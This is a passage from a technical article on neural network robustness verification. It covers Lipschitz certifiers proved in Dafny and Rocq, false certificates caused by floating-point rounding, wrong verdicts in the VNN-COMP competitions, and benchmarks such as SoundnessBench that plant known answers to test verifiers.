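Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the operator norm from above. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the operator norm. Each round multiplies the matrix's transpose by the matrix, which squares the operator norm exactly and increases the largest stretch relative to the others. After n rounds, the program takes the Frobenius norm of the result and then takes the square root n times. For the same matrix, the bound is 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one round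 and 2.001 after two.

The program calculates with exact fractions. To stop them from growing, it cuts the entries to 16 decimal places in each round and adds a bound on the error this causes. It computes square roots with an ancient method whose result is never below the true root. For the network with tiny weights, it gives a Lipschitz bound of 7.3 × 10^-12. This is far above the true value of 2.4 × 10^-38, but an overestimate is safe.

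Dafny checked the following theorem. Suppose the program uses a table of Lipschitz bounds to certify a list of scores at radius e. Then, for any network N and input v, if the table is valid for N and N(v) equals exactly those scores, N gives the same class to all inputs within e of v. A companion theorem shows that the first stage produces valid tables.

This result covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It relies on Dafny and on a few mathematical facts that Tobler and colleagues stated as axioms, such as the two facts about norms behind Gram iteration. Its main limit is that the specification defines the network with real numbers. Tobler and colleagues named the gap between that definition and floating-point execution as a key subject for future work.

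Within those limits, the program works well. It certified 95.74% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, against 95.76% for the unproved certifier on the same network. Attacks showed that the true share of robust images is at most 1.72 percentage points higher than the proved figure. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, after which certifying each output took about 8 milliseconds.

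### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem refers to the real-valued network N twice, and a deployed network differs from N in both places. The user passes the certifier rounded scores, which rarely equal N(v) exactly. The theorem's conclusion is about the class that N gives to nearby inputs, whereas the user runs the rounded network. The theorem remains true, but its conditions do not hold for the system in use.

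Murray, one of the three people who wrote the certifier, searched for inputs where this matters. His program starts from a test image and uses a standard attack to find a nearby image of another class. It repeatedly halves the line between the two until the certifier accepts one image at a radius that includes an image on the other side of the class boundary. It then moves the certified image outwards as far as the certificate allows. The program found 30 such pairs for each of the three networks (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10) in each of 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. A separate check in exact fractions confirmed the distances and the certifier's test for every pair.

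The radii mentioned earlier for 32-bit arithmetic were tiny, at most about 2 × 10^-6, because a loose Lipschitz bound gives protection in proportion to the radius. In the toy network, L exceeds the margin's true slope by 1.41, so the check requires more margin than necessary, by 1.41 times the radius. At a radius of 1, this extra margin is far larger than any rounding error. At a radius of 10^-8, it is 1.4 × 10^-8, less than the network's rounding error of up to 2.4 × 10^-7. Rounding error does not shrink with the radius, so false certificates on ordinary networks appear where the radius is tiny.

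Coarser arithmetic can make false certificates appear at larger radii. In 16-bit formats, Murray found them more easily, and at radii large enough to be meaningful. A hostile designer can also cause this. The MNIST network with huge biases, described earlier, got false certificates at the full radius of 0.3, and variants of the other two networks with biases of three and four million got them at their own standard radii.

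### Adding the rounding error to the check

The original test asks whether the margin m exceeds L × e. Murray subtracts two more terms:

computed margin at x − L × e − (E_ctr + E_ball) > 0.

E_ctr bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at the input x, and E_ball bounds it at any other input in the region, a ball of radius e centred on x. The exact margin at x is at least the computed one minus E_ctr. Moving to another input in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most L × e, and the computed margin there is at least the exact one minus E_ball. So if the computed margin at x is greater than E_ctr + L × e + E_ball, the deployed network gives the same class throughout the ball.

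Computing these terms takes two quantities per layer. One, r, limits how large the layer's values can be. The other, D, limits how far the computed values can be from the exact ones. D starts at zero, and for a ReLU network each layer updates it roughly as follows:

new D = (norm of W) × old D + κ × (norm of |W|) × r + u × (length of b).

Here W is the layer's weight matrix, |W| is W with all signs made positive, b is the list of biases and u is the unit roundoff. The factor κ is about (n + 1) × u for a layer with n inputs, since each output adds up n products. Multiplying by the norm of W carries earlier errors forward, and the other terms add new errors. A separate check at each layer ensures that no number in the ball can grow too large for the format.

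For the toy network in 32-bit arithmetic, with x = (1, 0.5) and a radius of 1, this gives an E_ctr of about 1.4 × 10^-6 and an E_ball of about 2.4 × 10^-6. The test becomes 3.5 − 2.83 − 0.000004 > 0, which holds by a wide margin, so the certificate is still valid. The bounds are cautious, since the real rounding error in this network is about ten times smaller than E_ball.

In the sabotaged MNIST network, the huge biases on the 128 neurons of the last hidden layer make r at least 1.1 × 10^7. With κ about 7.7 × 10^-6, the output layer alone adds an error term of about 87 times the length of its weights. No realistic margin is that large, so the new check certifies nothing for this network. The check also rejected every pair from the search on ordinary networks, in all eight combinations of network and format that Murray tested.

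Murray formalised the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, on top of LAProof, a library of machine-checked error bounds for linear algebra. The proofs run to about 9,000 lines. Besides Rocq's standard axioms, they assume that the operator norm exists and has nine textbook properties. Murray writes that he developed the theorems in conversation with ChatGPT and had Claude Code turn them into Rocq proofs over several weeks. Rocq checks each step regardless of who wrote it, so the definitions and theorem statements were the parts that needed human care, and he audited these by hand.

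The program that performs the check is about 2,000 lines of Python, also written with Claude Code, and its code has not been proved correct. Murray compared its exact-arithmetic calculations with the verified certifier's output and audited the rest. The Python program's theorem is about the right arithmetic, whereas the Dafny program has verified code but a theorem about the wrong arithmetic.

The theorem assumes that very small results round in the standard way. Murray found that TensorFlow instead replaces 32-bit results below about 10^-38 with zero and offers no supported way to turn this off. He worked out slightly larger error terms that cover this behaviour, but he has not formalised them in Rocq, and he ran his experiments on other software. The theorem also does not cover hardware-specific routines that depart from standard arithmetic.

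### How many certificates are lost

The table gives the share of 10,000 test images that pass the check with and without the new terms, for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Network | Radius | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding terms | Average rise in the margin required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 4% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 9% |
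| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 109% |

The repair loses 24 of 9,574 certificates on MNIST and 2,722 of 4,612 on CIFAR-10. Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates were probably true, because the error terms are worst-case limits and Murray's search among ordinary 8-bit images, described earlier, found no counterexample for that network.

A classifier for handwritten letters and digits with the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network lost less than one percentage point, and Murray attributes the difference to the task. Width also matters somewhat. When he trained networks on a particle physics dataset with hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons wide, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

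Much of the loss can be recovered when a network is tested before deployment and there is time for extra computation. Murray's hybrid method runs the same image in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the results differ. This measured difference replaces most of the worst-case limit in E_ctr, with a small extra term to cover the error in the 64-bit run. The method does not work for E_ball, which has to cover inputs that nobody has run. A further mode takes more measurements from the 64-bit run. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is 35.95% when the check ignores rounding, 16.96% with the plain repair, 25.57% with the hybrid method and 27.52% with the further mode.

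The repair helps least in low-precision formats, where rounding causes the most trouble. In 16-bit arithmetic, no test image gets a certificate. The unit roundoff is about 4.9 × 10^-4, so the relative error bound for a sum of 784 products can be nearly 40%, and for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image it exceeds 100%.

### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepPoly, is one of the few verifiers that aim to account for rounding in the deployed network. Murray compared his method with the GPU version of DeepPoly. His method limits the Euclidean distance, while DeepPoly limits the change to each pixel, so he chose a pixel limit small enough that DeepPoly's region fits inside his own. This makes DeepPoly's task slightly easier.

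ERAN always passes 64-bit numbers to this version of DeepPoly, which then certifies a 64-bit run of the network, although these networks run in 32 bits. DeepPoly has a 32-bit mode, but in that mode it also does its own calculations in 32 bits and loses precision. For a fairer test, Murray modified DeepPoly to calculate in 64 bits and allow for 32-bit rounding in the network. His version ignores the rounding of additions, an omission that favours DeepPoly.

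The figures below are the shares of test images both correctly classified and certified, and Murray's 32-bit column uses his most precise mode.

| Network | Murray, ignoring rounding | Murray, 32-bit | DeepPoly, ignoring rounding | DeepPoly, 32-bit, modified | DeepPoly, 32-bit, as supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
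| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |

On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly is more precise than Murray's method if rounding is ignored, but it loses more than nine tenths of its certificates when rounding is taken into account. DeepPoly adds a rounding allowance to every product, and these allowances compound through the layers, whereas Murray's method makes one deduction from the final margin. Murray's method is also much faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 for the modified DeepPoly on a graphics processor. Murray's times exclude computing the norms, which he now does in 64-bit arithmetic with tracked rounding error instead of exact fractions. This takes 20 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 19 hours for the Dafny program.

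Neither tool loses any certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, so a user who can run the network in 64 bits gets protection against rounding with almost no drawback.

The comparison favours Murray's method in one respect, because Leino's training method keeps the Lipschitz bounds of all these networks small, as Murray's method requires. DeepPoly does not depend on a single sensitivity bound for the whole network, so it could well outperform Murray's method on normally trained networks.

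## Wrong verdicts in the verification competition

Researchers deliberately produced most of the false certificates described so far, but verifiers also give wrong answers when nobody is trying to cause an error. Reluplex's developers never ruled out such errors, and large benchmarks later revealed occasional mistakes by both Reluplex and MIPVerify.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, gives better evidence of how common such mistakes are than scattered reports like these. The organisers run many verifiers on the same problems and compare the answers.

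Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks, which are sets of related questions about one network or a family of networks. Each question, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The 2023 benchmarks included the ACAS Xu networks, traffic sign classifiers, and networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent.

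### How the organisers judge an answer

A correct certificate or counterexample earns 10 points, and a tool that returns "unknown" or runs out of time earns none. A wrong answer loses 150 points, a larger penalty than in 2022, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the answer has more than a 15 in 16 chance (about 94%) of being right.

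The organisers usually don't know the correct answer to an instance, so when tools disagree they rely on the counterexample check described earlier. If the reported input lies in the region and violates the property, every tool that certified the instance loses 150 points. If the input is missing or invalid, the tool that reported the violation loses 150 points instead. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, every certificate for that instance counts as correct.

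A counterexample scores as many points as a certificate, so developers have a reason to make their tools search for one, and some tools do so before they attempt a proof. At least one tool will therefore probably find any easy violation on a popular benchmark. But when no tool finds a counterexample, the correct answer is unknown, because the certificates may be true or every search may have failed.

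The scoring limits the penalty, because the organisers convert each tool's points on a benchmark into a percentage of the best tool's points and count a negative total as zero. In 2023, the verifier NeuralSAT scored −5,250 points on the traffic sign benchmark and received 0%, the same as a tool that had answered nothing. A single error can hurt a strong tool more. α,β-CROWN answered 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances correctly and one wrongly, which put it fifth of six on that benchmark, behind tools that had solved fewer instances.

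Even the rules for judging a counterexample have caused trouble. Tools were supposed to report the violating input together with the network's output, but in 2023 several left out the output or gave one that differed from the organisers' own calculation. The rules did not clearly cover this case. The organisers ignored the reported outputs and recalculated them, but they also published the ranking under a stricter reading. In that ranking, PyRAT, a French verifier, would have dropped from third place to fifth, with 276.6 points instead of 585.5 for the same verdicts.

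### Counterexamples just outside the region

Rounding makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. MILP solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a numerical tolerance, which is 10^-6 by default in Gurobi. A solver can therefore return an input that lies slightly outside the specified input region.

In the toy network, the lowest output over the region is −4, so the property y > −4.0000005 is true. A solver with a tolerance of 10^-6 may still return the input (2.0000004, 2.0000004), where y = −4.0000008. If the organisers check the region strictly, they reject this input, and the tool that reported it loses 150 points because of rounding alone. If they allow the same tolerance as the solver, they accept it, and every tool that correctly certified the property loses 150 points.

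The tolerance therefore determines which kind of mistake the organisers make. With a strict check, they never reject a correct certificate because of an input outside the region, but they penalise tools whose solvers are slightly inexact. A tool can guard against this by moving its input back inside the region and running the network again before it reports a violation. Some cases remain doubtful even with a strict check, because the organisers' own run of the network also has rounding error.

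### Wrong verdicts in 2023 and 2024

The reports for these two years list each tool's penalties under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The heading covers three failures: a false certificate, a report of a violation that does not exist, and a correct report of a violation without a valid counterexample. Only a false certificate would mislead someone who relied on the verifier for safety.

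| Year | Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred | Cause given by the organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | NeuralSAT | 35 | traffic signs | misread constraints |
| 2023 | NNV | 35 | 27 on aircraft parts, 8 on database networks | none |
| 2023 | α,β-CROWN | 1 | ACAS Xu | none |
| 2024 | Marabou | 403 | 402 on sentence classifiers, 1 on ACAS Xu | none |
| 2024 | NeuralSAT | 281 | eight benchmarks | format of the answers |
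| 2024 | CORA | 101 | three benchmarks | format of the answers |
| 2024 | nnenum | 2 | 1 on sentence classifiers, 1 on an aircraft taxiing network | none |

The 2023 figures cover the ten scored benchmarks, and the 2024 figures the twelve main-track benchmarks. Penalties amounted to about 2.6% of all the tools' answers in 2023 and 7.5% in 2024. These rates are a poor measure of how often certificates are false.

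Almost half of the penalties in 2024 were for correct answers in the wrong format. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that NeuralSAT and CORA gave their answers in a format that the scoring program did not expect. The developers did not notice because the answers looked right at submission, and the organisers ran the scoring program only later. Once the organisers had corrected for the format, NeuralSAT rose from eighth and last place to second. The organisers planned to run the scoring program at submission in future, and to give unreadable answers zero points instead of a penalty.

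NeuralSAT's 35 errors in 2023 were also attributed to a software fault, this time involving constraints in the database benchmark. That explanation names the wrong benchmark, since the detailed results show no NeuralSAT penalties there and all 35 on the traffic signs. A verifier that misreads the constraints may prove the wrong property even if its proof method is sound.

The detailed results help explain some of the penalties that have no stated cause. NNV, a verifier written in MATLAB, lost points on eight database instances. No other tool found a violation in that benchmark, so no rival's counterexample can have disproved a certificate from NNV. NNV must have reported violations that it could not support. Its other 27 penalties match the number of aircraft part instances that other tools showed to be violated. NNV received no credit for any of those violations, so either it certified false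 properties or its counterexamples were invalid. A year later it solved all 62 instances of a newly drawn version of the aircraft part benchmark, which suggests that its developers had fixed a fault.

In 2024, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, received 402 of its 403 penalties on a benchmark of 1,080 instances. The benchmark used two networks that classify sentences, for example to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN solved every instance without a penalty, certifying 421 and finding counterexamples for 659. Marabou received credit for 300 certificates and 375 counterexamples, and was penalized on 402 of the remaining 405 instances. No tool found a valid counterexample for 121 of those 405 instances, and at least one tool did for the other 284.

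At least 118 of the 402 errors must therefore fall on instances without a valid counterexample, where Marabou can only have reported an unsupported violation. The remaining 281 to 284 could be false certificates, or correct reports of a violation with a faulty input. Rounding is unlikely to explain errors on 37% of all instances, because the networks are tiny, with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons. A misread property or a badly written answer would fit this pattern better.

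If the organisers' explanation for NeuralSAT and CORA is right, 382 of the 858 penalties in the table were due to format problems. At least 126 more were for unsupported reports of a violation by NNV and Marabou. That leaves at most 350 that could be false certificates, and the true number may be far lower. The organisers publish each tool's answers and the scoring scripts, so anyone could count the false certificates exactly.

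Rounding is not among the stated causes in either year. Rounding errors would probably produce isolated wrong answers on borderline instances, rather than dozens on one benchmark. Only four penalties fit this pattern: one for α,β-CROWN in 2023, one for Marabou on ACAS Xu in 2024, and two for nnenum. An ordinary bug that appears only in rare situations would produce the same pattern, so even these four are weak evidence of rounding errors. α,β-CROWN also got three penalties in 2023 on older benchmarks that the organisers ran without scoring.

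The scoring may also contain errors. In 2023, α,β-CROWN received credit for 194 certificates on the database benchmark, and NNV received credit for two counterexamples. The benchmark had 194 instances in 2024. If it had the same number in 2023, the two tools contradicted each other on two instances and both got points for them.

### Two hundred certificates for vision transformers

The most instructive failure is missing from the penalty counts. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the others. This calculation multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, and it uses softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares adding up to 1. The exact encoding of a ReLU network needs neither operation, so transformers are harder to verify.

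The team trained two small transformers on CIFAR-10, with about 60% and 62% accuracy, and asked whether changing every pixel by up to 1/255 could change the classification. To get difficult instances, they removed the images that a simple bound propagation method proved robust and those for which an attack found a counterexample. From the rest they drew 100 images per network, with a time limit of 100 seconds for each.

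Marabou certified all 200 instances. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition overall and was built by the team that had designed the benchmark, certified 79. Neither tool found a counterexample, so all the certificates counted as correct under the rules. Marabou received the full 100 points for the benchmark and α,β-CROWN received 39.5.

After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou's method was unsound on these networks. Marabou first computed limits on each neuron with bound propagation, in the style of DeepPoly, then used Gurobi to search the region for an input that violates the property. If Gurobi returned "infeasible", meaning that no such input exists, Marabou issued a certificate. But the Marabou team explained in a footnote to the competition report that Gurobi can return this result "on benchmarks where counter-examples are expected". The team did not say there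 what in Gurobi caused the wrong results, or whether different settings would have prevented them.

It also does not describe how the α,β-CROWN team noticed the fault. They had an obvious way to test for it, because they had already found counterexamples for some images when they filtered the test set, and a sound verifier can never certify those images. A perfect score on a benchmark designed to be hard may also have made them suspicious.

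It is unknown how many of the 200 certificates were false. α,β-CROWN independently certified 79 of the instances, and an attack with 1,000 random restarts failed on all 200, so many of the properties may well be true. But Marabou's certificates were no evidence that they were. A program that returned "certified" for every instance without analyzing the network would have achieved the same perfect score, because the benchmark's designers had removed every image with a known counterexample, and those images could have exposed such a program.

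Brix and colleagues added a note that they might revise the results, but left the scores in the report unchanged. Without its 100 points for the transformers, Marabou would have had 494.1 points and dropped from second place to fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT.

The benchmark returned in 2024, but this time the α,β-CROWN team warned in its description that the benchmark might not reveal unsound verifiers. Marabou's entry in that year's report still had the same footnote that its team was working on the problem. Marabou does not appear in the 2024 results for the transformers, where α,β-CROWN certified 84 instances and NeuralSAT certified 11.

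### What the counts leave out

The vision transformer case was discovered because a rival team examined Marabou's results. The competition has no procedure that would have found it, so the number of similar cases is unknown. A tool without penalties is not necessarily sound, since Marabou had none in 2023. PyRAT had none in 2023 or 2024. This is consistent with its developers' statement that its bounds allow for floating-point error, but the competition cannot confirm it.

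The chance of detecting a false certificate depends heavily on the benchmark. On the traffic sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of 45 instances in 2023 and for all 45 in 2024, so a tool that wrongly certified these networks would almost certainly have lost points. For two image classification benchmarks in 2024, the designers kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% in one case, to expose unsound tools. By contrast, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with results on a benchmark of power grid networks in 2023, so its 18 certificates there, which counted as correct, could not be compared with other tools' results.

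Agreement between tools is weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems, because the tools are not independent. In 2023, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT all used Gurobi for at least some of their work, and nnenum offered it as an option. If Gurobi wrongly returns "infeasible", several verifiers could issue the same false certificate. Brix and colleagues also observe that the best tools are converging on one approach, bound propagation on graphics processors within a branch-and-bound search. Tools that share this approach may also share its weaknesses.

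The organisers check every counterexample with onnxruntime on their own machine. They can't detect a certificate that is false only on other hardware or with other software, such as one for the networks that Szász and colleagues built. None of the benchmarks in 2023 or 2024 was designed to exploit rounding. A low error count in the competition is therefore no evidence that a verifier would give correct verdicts on networks from a hostile supplier.

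Entrants also prepare for the benchmarks. According to the VNN-COMP 2025 website, the organisers fixed the benchmarks on 21 June and teams had to submit their tools by 14 July, which left about three weeks to adjust each verifier to the kinds of networks it would face. The organisers draw the final instances at random after submission, so a team can't simply memorise the answers, but it can choose settings for each benchmark and fix any bugs that the published examples reveal. Since 2024, the teams have also voted on which benchmarks belong to the main track.

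Preparation may matter a lot, as the NNV team's entries illustrate. In 2023 the team used the same approach on every benchmark, without tuning, and NNV got 35 penalties in the scored benchmarks. In 2024 they adapted the approach to each benchmark, and NNV got none, though other changes to the tool may explain the improvement. Still, someone who runs a verifier on a new kind of network is closer to the NNV team's situation in 2023, and can probably expect more errors than the winners' records suggest.

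The competition may exaggerate the problem in one respect. Each tool must read many unfamiliar networks and properties in a common format and write answers that another program can parse, and these steps caused much of the trouble in the table. An engineer who verifies one network with one tool can check by hand that the tool has read the property correctly.

The scoring rules also let tools earn points without proving anything. The 2025 competition included SobolBox, which runs the network on many sampled inputs and then refines the most extreme ones. Its developer calls its answer that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound", in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues. Such a tool earns 10 points for each certificate that nobody refutes, as a verifier with a proof does. SobolBox finished last of the seven tools that year. The 2025 benchmarks also included instances whose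 correct answers the designers knew in advance, so a tool could lose points for a false certificate even if no competitor found the counterexample.

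## Test networks with known answers, and the bugs they found

When no tool in the competition finds a counterexample, as with Marabou's 200 certificates for vision transformers, the correct answer stays unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by building networks whose answers they already know. They can plant a counterexample in a network, which makes any certificate for it false, or build a network they can prove robust on paper, so a reported violation must be an error.

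### Planting a counterexample that attacks miss

A useful test network has a counterexample that the testers know about but attacks miss. Many verifiers begin with a quick attack that follows the gradient of the network's scores, and they start their proof only if it fails. If the counterexample is easy to find, the proof code never runs, and any bug in it goes unnoticed.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) train networks that have such counterexamples. Each input is a random list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels chosen at random. The radius is 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the inputs, they pick a random point near a corner of the region, where every coordinate has moved by at least 98% of the radius, and train the network to misclassify it. The other half have no planted point, so a developer can't assume that every certificate on the benchmark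 is wrong.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One of them concerns the planted points and is the average of

max(0, score of the right class − score of the wrong class + 0.01).

The capped objective is zero as soon as the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training doesn't push the lead any wider. The usual objective keeps widening it, which Zhou and colleagues found makes the counterexample easier for attacks to find. They compared the two objectives on one type of convolutional network, with ten planted points per network. The usual objective left at most 1.2 of them hidden from attacks on average, and the capped one left between 5.8 and 10.

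The other quantity comes from adversarial training. In each round, the program attacks the current network around every input and trains the network to classify correctly the points that the attack found. This training conflicts with the planted counterexample, which lies in the same region, and correcting the network at a new point often undoes an earlier correction. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on all the points from the last 300 rounds, which they call a sliding window. When they kept only the latest point, or the last ten, no counterexample stayed hidden.

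After training, the researchers ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every instance on which an attack succeeded. This left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. These are in 26 small networks of nine designs, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

The surviving counterexamples lie in tiny pockets. In one network with 25 inputs and an input region of radius 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 2.6 × 10^-4 from the counterexample. If a pocket extended that far in every direction, a random point from the region would have a probability of about 10^-82 of landing in it.

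### Which verifiers issued false certificates

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers: the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. Each had a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits the problem by fixing neurons as on or off and one that divides the input region. No verifier issued a false certificate on the 16 plain ReLU networks or the two with sigmoid activations. The table shows the number of false certificates for the five networks on which at least one verifier issued one.

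| Verifier | Average pooling, radius 0.2 (1 hidden counterexample) | Average pooling, radius 0.5 (9) | Tanh (10) | Transformer, 25 inputs (10) | Transformer, 75 inputs (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
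| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | unsupported | unsupported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | unsupported | unsupported |

The errors on average pooling came from code that computed correct limits only when the layer's kernel size equaled its stride. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the values in each window. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. The two are often equal, so the windows sit side by side. For any other stride, the code returned wrong limits without a warning.

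Average pooling with windows of width 2 turns the row 0, 6, 6, 0 into 3 and 3 if the stride is 2, but into 3, 6 and 3 if the stride is 1. A verifier that assumed a stride of 2 when the network used 1 would certify that no average exceeds 3, although the network computes a 6.

The faulty code was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds, so in the competition the two verifiers would have confirmed each other's false certificates. Two of the benchmark's designers, Keyi Shen and Huan Zhang, are also on the α,β-CROWN team, so they found this bug in their own tool. The auto_LiRPA developers have fixed it, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

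The specific cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the way the 2023 version used Gurobi's engine for quadratic problems. The 2024 version issued no false certificates on the tanh networks and doesn't support transformers.

Marabou wrongly certified 19 of the 20 transformer instances that had a planted counterexample. It also certified all 20 instances without one. The 2023 competition used different transformers, so this does not prove that any particular one of Marabou's 200 certificates there was false.

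### How large a bug has to be

Zhou and colleagues also planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see which ones the benchmark would catch. In one test, they shrank the input region and the limits on every neuron by a fixed fraction. On four small convolutional networks, the first false certificate appeared only when that fraction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. In another test, the verifiers skipped a random share of the subproblems created by branch and bound, and no false certificate appeared until they skipped at least 38%.

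These errors are large. Even shrinking the region by 3% excludes the planted counterexample, because each of its coordinates has moved by at least 98% of the radius. So a fast enough verifier with this bug would probably wrongly certify the instance. The broken verifiers didn't, most likely because they ran out of time. Even without the artificial bugs, the same two tools in the same mode certified only 35% of the regular instances on these networks.

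A verifier that passes SoundnessBench may still have small errors in its limits, because rounding errors of one part in ten million are far too small for the benchmark to detect. The benchmark is better suited to finding gross mistakes in the code for one kind of layer, like the bugs it found. Zhou and colleagues compare it to fuzzing, in which software engineers feed a program large numbers of simple artificial inputs to try to make it fail.

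The benchmark will also become less useful as attacks improve. A better attack may find counterexamples that today's attacks miss, and a verifier that uses it would report the violation without starting a proof. Zhou and colleagues suggest retraining the networks against each new attack.

### Known answers in the 2025 competition

The α,β-CROWN team proposed a version of SoundnessBench for the 2025 competition, and the other teams voted it into the main track. Every instance in this version has a planted counterexample, so any certificate a verifier issues is false. Kaulen and colleagues give two reasons to expect it to reveal few bugs. Its networks contain only fully connected layers, convolutions and ReLUs, on which no verifier had failed in the original study, and teams could read in its description that every instance has a counterexample.

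The 2025 competition apparently did not score tools against SoundnessBench's known answers. Kaulen and colleagues write that they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future competitions, which implies that a false certificate in 2025 was penalized only if some tool produced a valid counterexample. Under the strict check of counterexamples, the main track's only penalties went to SobolBox (55), NeuralSAT (5) and CORA (2), and SobolBox's developer did not list SoundnessBench among its benchmarks. The competition therefore probably recorded at most seven wrong answers on SoundnessBench. The true number of false certificates could be higher, because the tools may have missed some counterexamples.

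Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed another benchmark with known answers, SAT ReLU, which encodes logic puzzles as networks. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies every clause. Manino generated 50 puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't, so the benchmark tests for both false certificates and false counterexamples.

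The encoding uses one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One set of formulas that fits Manino's description has one neuron per clause. For the clause above it is

max(c − a − b, 0),

which is 1 if the clause fails (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 for every other combination. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. A verifier can also choose values between 0 and 1, such as a = 0.5, which mean nothing in the puzzle. The second output exists to exclude them. For each variable x it adds

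max(x, 0) − max(2x − 1, 0),

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. A violation is an input for which the first output is at least 1 and the second is at most 0, and it exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Rounding can hardly change the answer with these formulas. If a puzzle has no solution, the first output stays near or below 0 at every input whose values are all nearly 0 or 1. A solver tolerance of 10^-6 cannot close a gap of almost 1, so a wrong verdict would point to a bug or a much larger numerical failure.

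### Networks that are robust by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, take the opposite approach. They build networks whose robustness they can prove without a verifier, in ways meant to make the proof hard for one. The toy network from the first section needs only a small change to show one of their nine constructions. Let

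p = max(s + 1, 0) and q = max(1 − s, 0).

The two sums inside add up to 2 for every input, so at least one of them is 1 or more. If the right class's score is the larger of p and q and the other class's score is always 0, the margin is at least 1 everywhere. Plain interval bounds give a lower limit of only 0, because with s between −4 and 4 each sum lies between −3 and 5, and the bounds allow both neurons to be 0. The verifier has to split the problem to show that p and q are never both 0.

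Troxell and colleagues use up to 128 such pairs in one network and set the score to the smallest of the pairs' values. PyRAT certified all 14 instances of this type, α,β-CROWN 13, NeuralSAT six and Marabou two. nnenum, the fifth verifier in the study, could not process them.

Another construction puts a first layer in front of a network of any size. For each input value x, this layer computes

t + max(a − x, 0) + max(x − b, 0),

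which equals t for every x between a and b. If the region lies between a and b, the layer sends the whole region to a single point, and the rest of the network, however deep, gives the same scores for every input. A third uses convolutional layers that each shrink differences between inputs. If every layer shrinks them by a fifth, ten layers leave about 11% of the original difference, too little to change the class. Others use attention, the operation at the core of transformers, or polynomials in place of ReLUs.

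The last type starts from an ordinary ReLU network. A MILP solver finds the smallest change to the input that makes another class score as high as the correct one. The size of that change is the exact robustness radius, so the network is robust at any smaller radius but not at any larger one. A tester can make the verification problem as hard as desired by choosing a radius just below the exact one.

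Some of the known answers are more reliable than others. Most of the constructions come with a short proof, but the answers for the 31 exact-radius instances depend on a MILP solver, the kind of program whose errors the earlier sections describe. For the 22 polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched for a class boundary inside the region from 50 random starting points and kept the instance if they found none. This is good evidence, but a search can miss a boundary. If a verifier disagrees with the expected answer on one of these 53 instances, out of 225 in total, the expected answer could in principle be wrong.

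### Wrong answers near the exact radius

All 225 instances are robust, but Marabou reported five violations, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false reports to numerical tolerance. Some occurred at a radius of 0.999 times the exact one.

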